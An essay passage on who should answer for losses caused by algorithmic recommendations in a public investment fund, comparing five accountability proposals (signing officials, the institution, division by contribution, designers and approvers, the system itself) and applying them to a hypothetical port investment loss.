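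If she had read the file, she might have put the chance of a loss at 60%, which would raise the figure to 0.24. The formula does not determine whether to use what she believed or what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern leave that choice to the court in their example of a doctor who did not know a drug's side effects. They also deliberately leave out intentions, so a director who took a bribe to vote yes could have the same degree of blame as an honest colleague.

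These are serious limits for a court that wants to divide blame, but the measure can still be useful before anything has gone wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to find parts of a system whose failure would be enough to change the result. A fund could give its directors several old proposals, some with the analysis reversed, and count how many changed their votes. If three or more regularly did, the analysis could decide the outcome without having a vote of its own, and the fund would know that its board was not an independent check.

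### The people who designed and approved the system

The case for holding designers and managers responsible is that the person who chose the software affects every file, while an analyst affects only one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, and both can be met or missed long before an official sees a recommendation.

Under their tracking condition, the whole system, including its users, must respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. They describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves. The program that confused the mining company with another firm had a similar fault, since it responded to a name when the fund cared about forced labour.

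Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. That person may be a designer or manager rather than the user. They must have had the training and practical means to act, so picking someone after the accident does not satisfy the condition.

Researchers have not turned these ideas into an agreed test. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of work on medicine, found tracing in 17 of the texts it examined and tracking in 12, but no consistent picture of which conditions are essential. Kozlovski identifies a further problem, that good reasons often do not settle a choice. For example, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but also that they are not exactly equal.

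If a public fund has to choose between a port and a chain of hospitals, a program that scores them 81 and 79 makes the decision look like a calculation. The designer who set the weights may have effectively decided the outcome without knowing that either investment existed. Explaining the scores would not justify those weights, so somebody with authority would have to say that the fund preferred the port and answer questions about that choice.

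Green would have agencies address the main questions before adopting a system. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far the algorithm deserves trust, given the stakes. Choosing whole investments requires a lot of discretion, so people would make the choice, using software only if research showed that it helped. Timing thousands of small trades requires little discretion, so a well-tested program could do most of it alone.

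If people are to supervise the algorithm, the agency also has to test whether they can. Green proposes laboratory experiments, first with lay people and then with the officials who will use the system, and monitoring once it is in use. No policy he reviewed required such tests. Finally, the public or a democratically accountable body has to approve the written case. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. A state fund could hardly publish its trading methods for comment, but it could show the test results in confidence to a parliamentary committee.

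Responsibility for design can become another case of many hands. Thompson observes that an organisation's structure usually results from many decisions over a long time. Some of the people who made them have left, and others knew about a fault but lacked the power to correct it. Green's final stage would add the members of a council. They could later say that they had relied on the agency's tests, and the agency could say that it had the council's approval. Blaming the design also risks excusing too much, because a badly designed system does not make it acceptable for an official to ignore an obvious error on the first page.

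Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, with the duty to watch for faults in the structure and have them corrected. If they fail, a forum knows whom to question even when many others contributed to the harm. He admits the irony of responding to the problem of many hands by adding more people. The overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people often learn about an organisation's faults from colleagues they depend on.

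The assistant deputy minister in the Canadian grant example meets only part of this standard. She is easy to identify and knows the programme, but she also wants the software to succeed. A second official who worked outside the programme and had the power to suspend the tool would come closer to what Thompson has in mind.

### The system itself

The remaining proposal accepts that there is a responsibility gap and would hold the machine itself responsible. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposes five criteria for a purely legal form of responsibility, which avoids the question of whether a machine has a mind. Companies can already own property and owe debts, and their legal status doesn't depend on having feelings. A program with its own insurance or reserve could pay an injured person immediately, and nobody would have to invent a fault by an analyst who had done her job properly.

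A penalty has no effect on a program, whereas punishing a company can affect its managers and owners. If an agency switches a program off, the people who chose it may keep their jobs and buy another. They might take more risks if they knew that the program would be held formally responsible for the damage.

Compensation does not depend on punishment, as Matthias's supporters could reply, but someone has to fund it. If the supplier fills the reserve, the arrangement works like product insurance, and if the agency fills it, the public pays in advance. Both may be sensible ways to cover losses that nobody could have prevented, but neither requires the program to be responsible.

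### One loss under all five proposals

In a hypothetical case, a fund pays $200 million for a fifth of a company that runs a container terminal. A program had ranked the company first among 60 candidates. The program counted a container twice if it arrived on one ship and left on another, so its forecast of the terminal's income was too high. An analyst had two days to review the proposal. She checked the price and the company's debts but not the cargo figures, and recommended the purchase. The eight directors read her two-page note and approved the purchase unanimously.

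Two years later the fund sells the shares for $120 million. Outside reviewers attribute $50 million of the loss to the counting error and $30 million to an unexpected slump in trade. The head of investments had approved the program after testing it on banks and retailers, but never on a port. The analyst says she might have proposed the terminal anyway, and nobody can prove whether she would have.

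| Proposal | Who answers | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The official who signs | The eight directors, for the whole $80 million | They relied on a note, and its author is an easier target |
| The institution | The fund, for the whole $80 million | The public owns the fund, so any compensation would come from its own money |
| Division by contribution | Each director with a degree of 1/4, and the analyst with 1 if the board would have refused without her support | The program's degree depends on whether she would have found the terminal herself |
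| Those who designed and approved the system | The head of investments and the supplier, for the $50 million | The cargo figures that the analyst did not check receive little attention |
| The system | The program | It has no money and cannot take part in a hearing |

Under every proposal, an investigator would examine the same evidence: the forecast, the tests, the analyst's note and the papers the directors received. None of the proposals lets the fund end the matter by saying the software made a mistake. Even if the program were legally responsible, somebody would have to speak for it and provide the money.

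The board is also partly answerable under the first four. The directors approved the purchase, they act for the institution, and their votes have a degree above zero. They are also responsible for overseeing the managers who used an untested tool for a purchase of this size. They would be to blame for the slump as well only under the strictest version of the signature rule.

The proposals differ most in how they treat the analyst. Division by contribution can give her four times a director's degree of responsibility, although she had two days and no vote. If the fund alone answers, she may face no questions. Thompson's questions about knowledge and freedom give a fairer result than either. She did not choose the deadline, but she knew that she had not checked the cargo figures and did not tell the board. One sentence in her note saying so would have moved most of the responsibility to the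 directors, who could have waited another week.

The supplier's responsibility depends on what it knew. If it had discovered the double counting months earlier and told nobody, the head of investments and the analyst would both deserve less blame, but still some. The fund might also have a claim under its contract with the supplier. Such a claim is the only way in this case that the public could recover some of the $50 million from anyone else.
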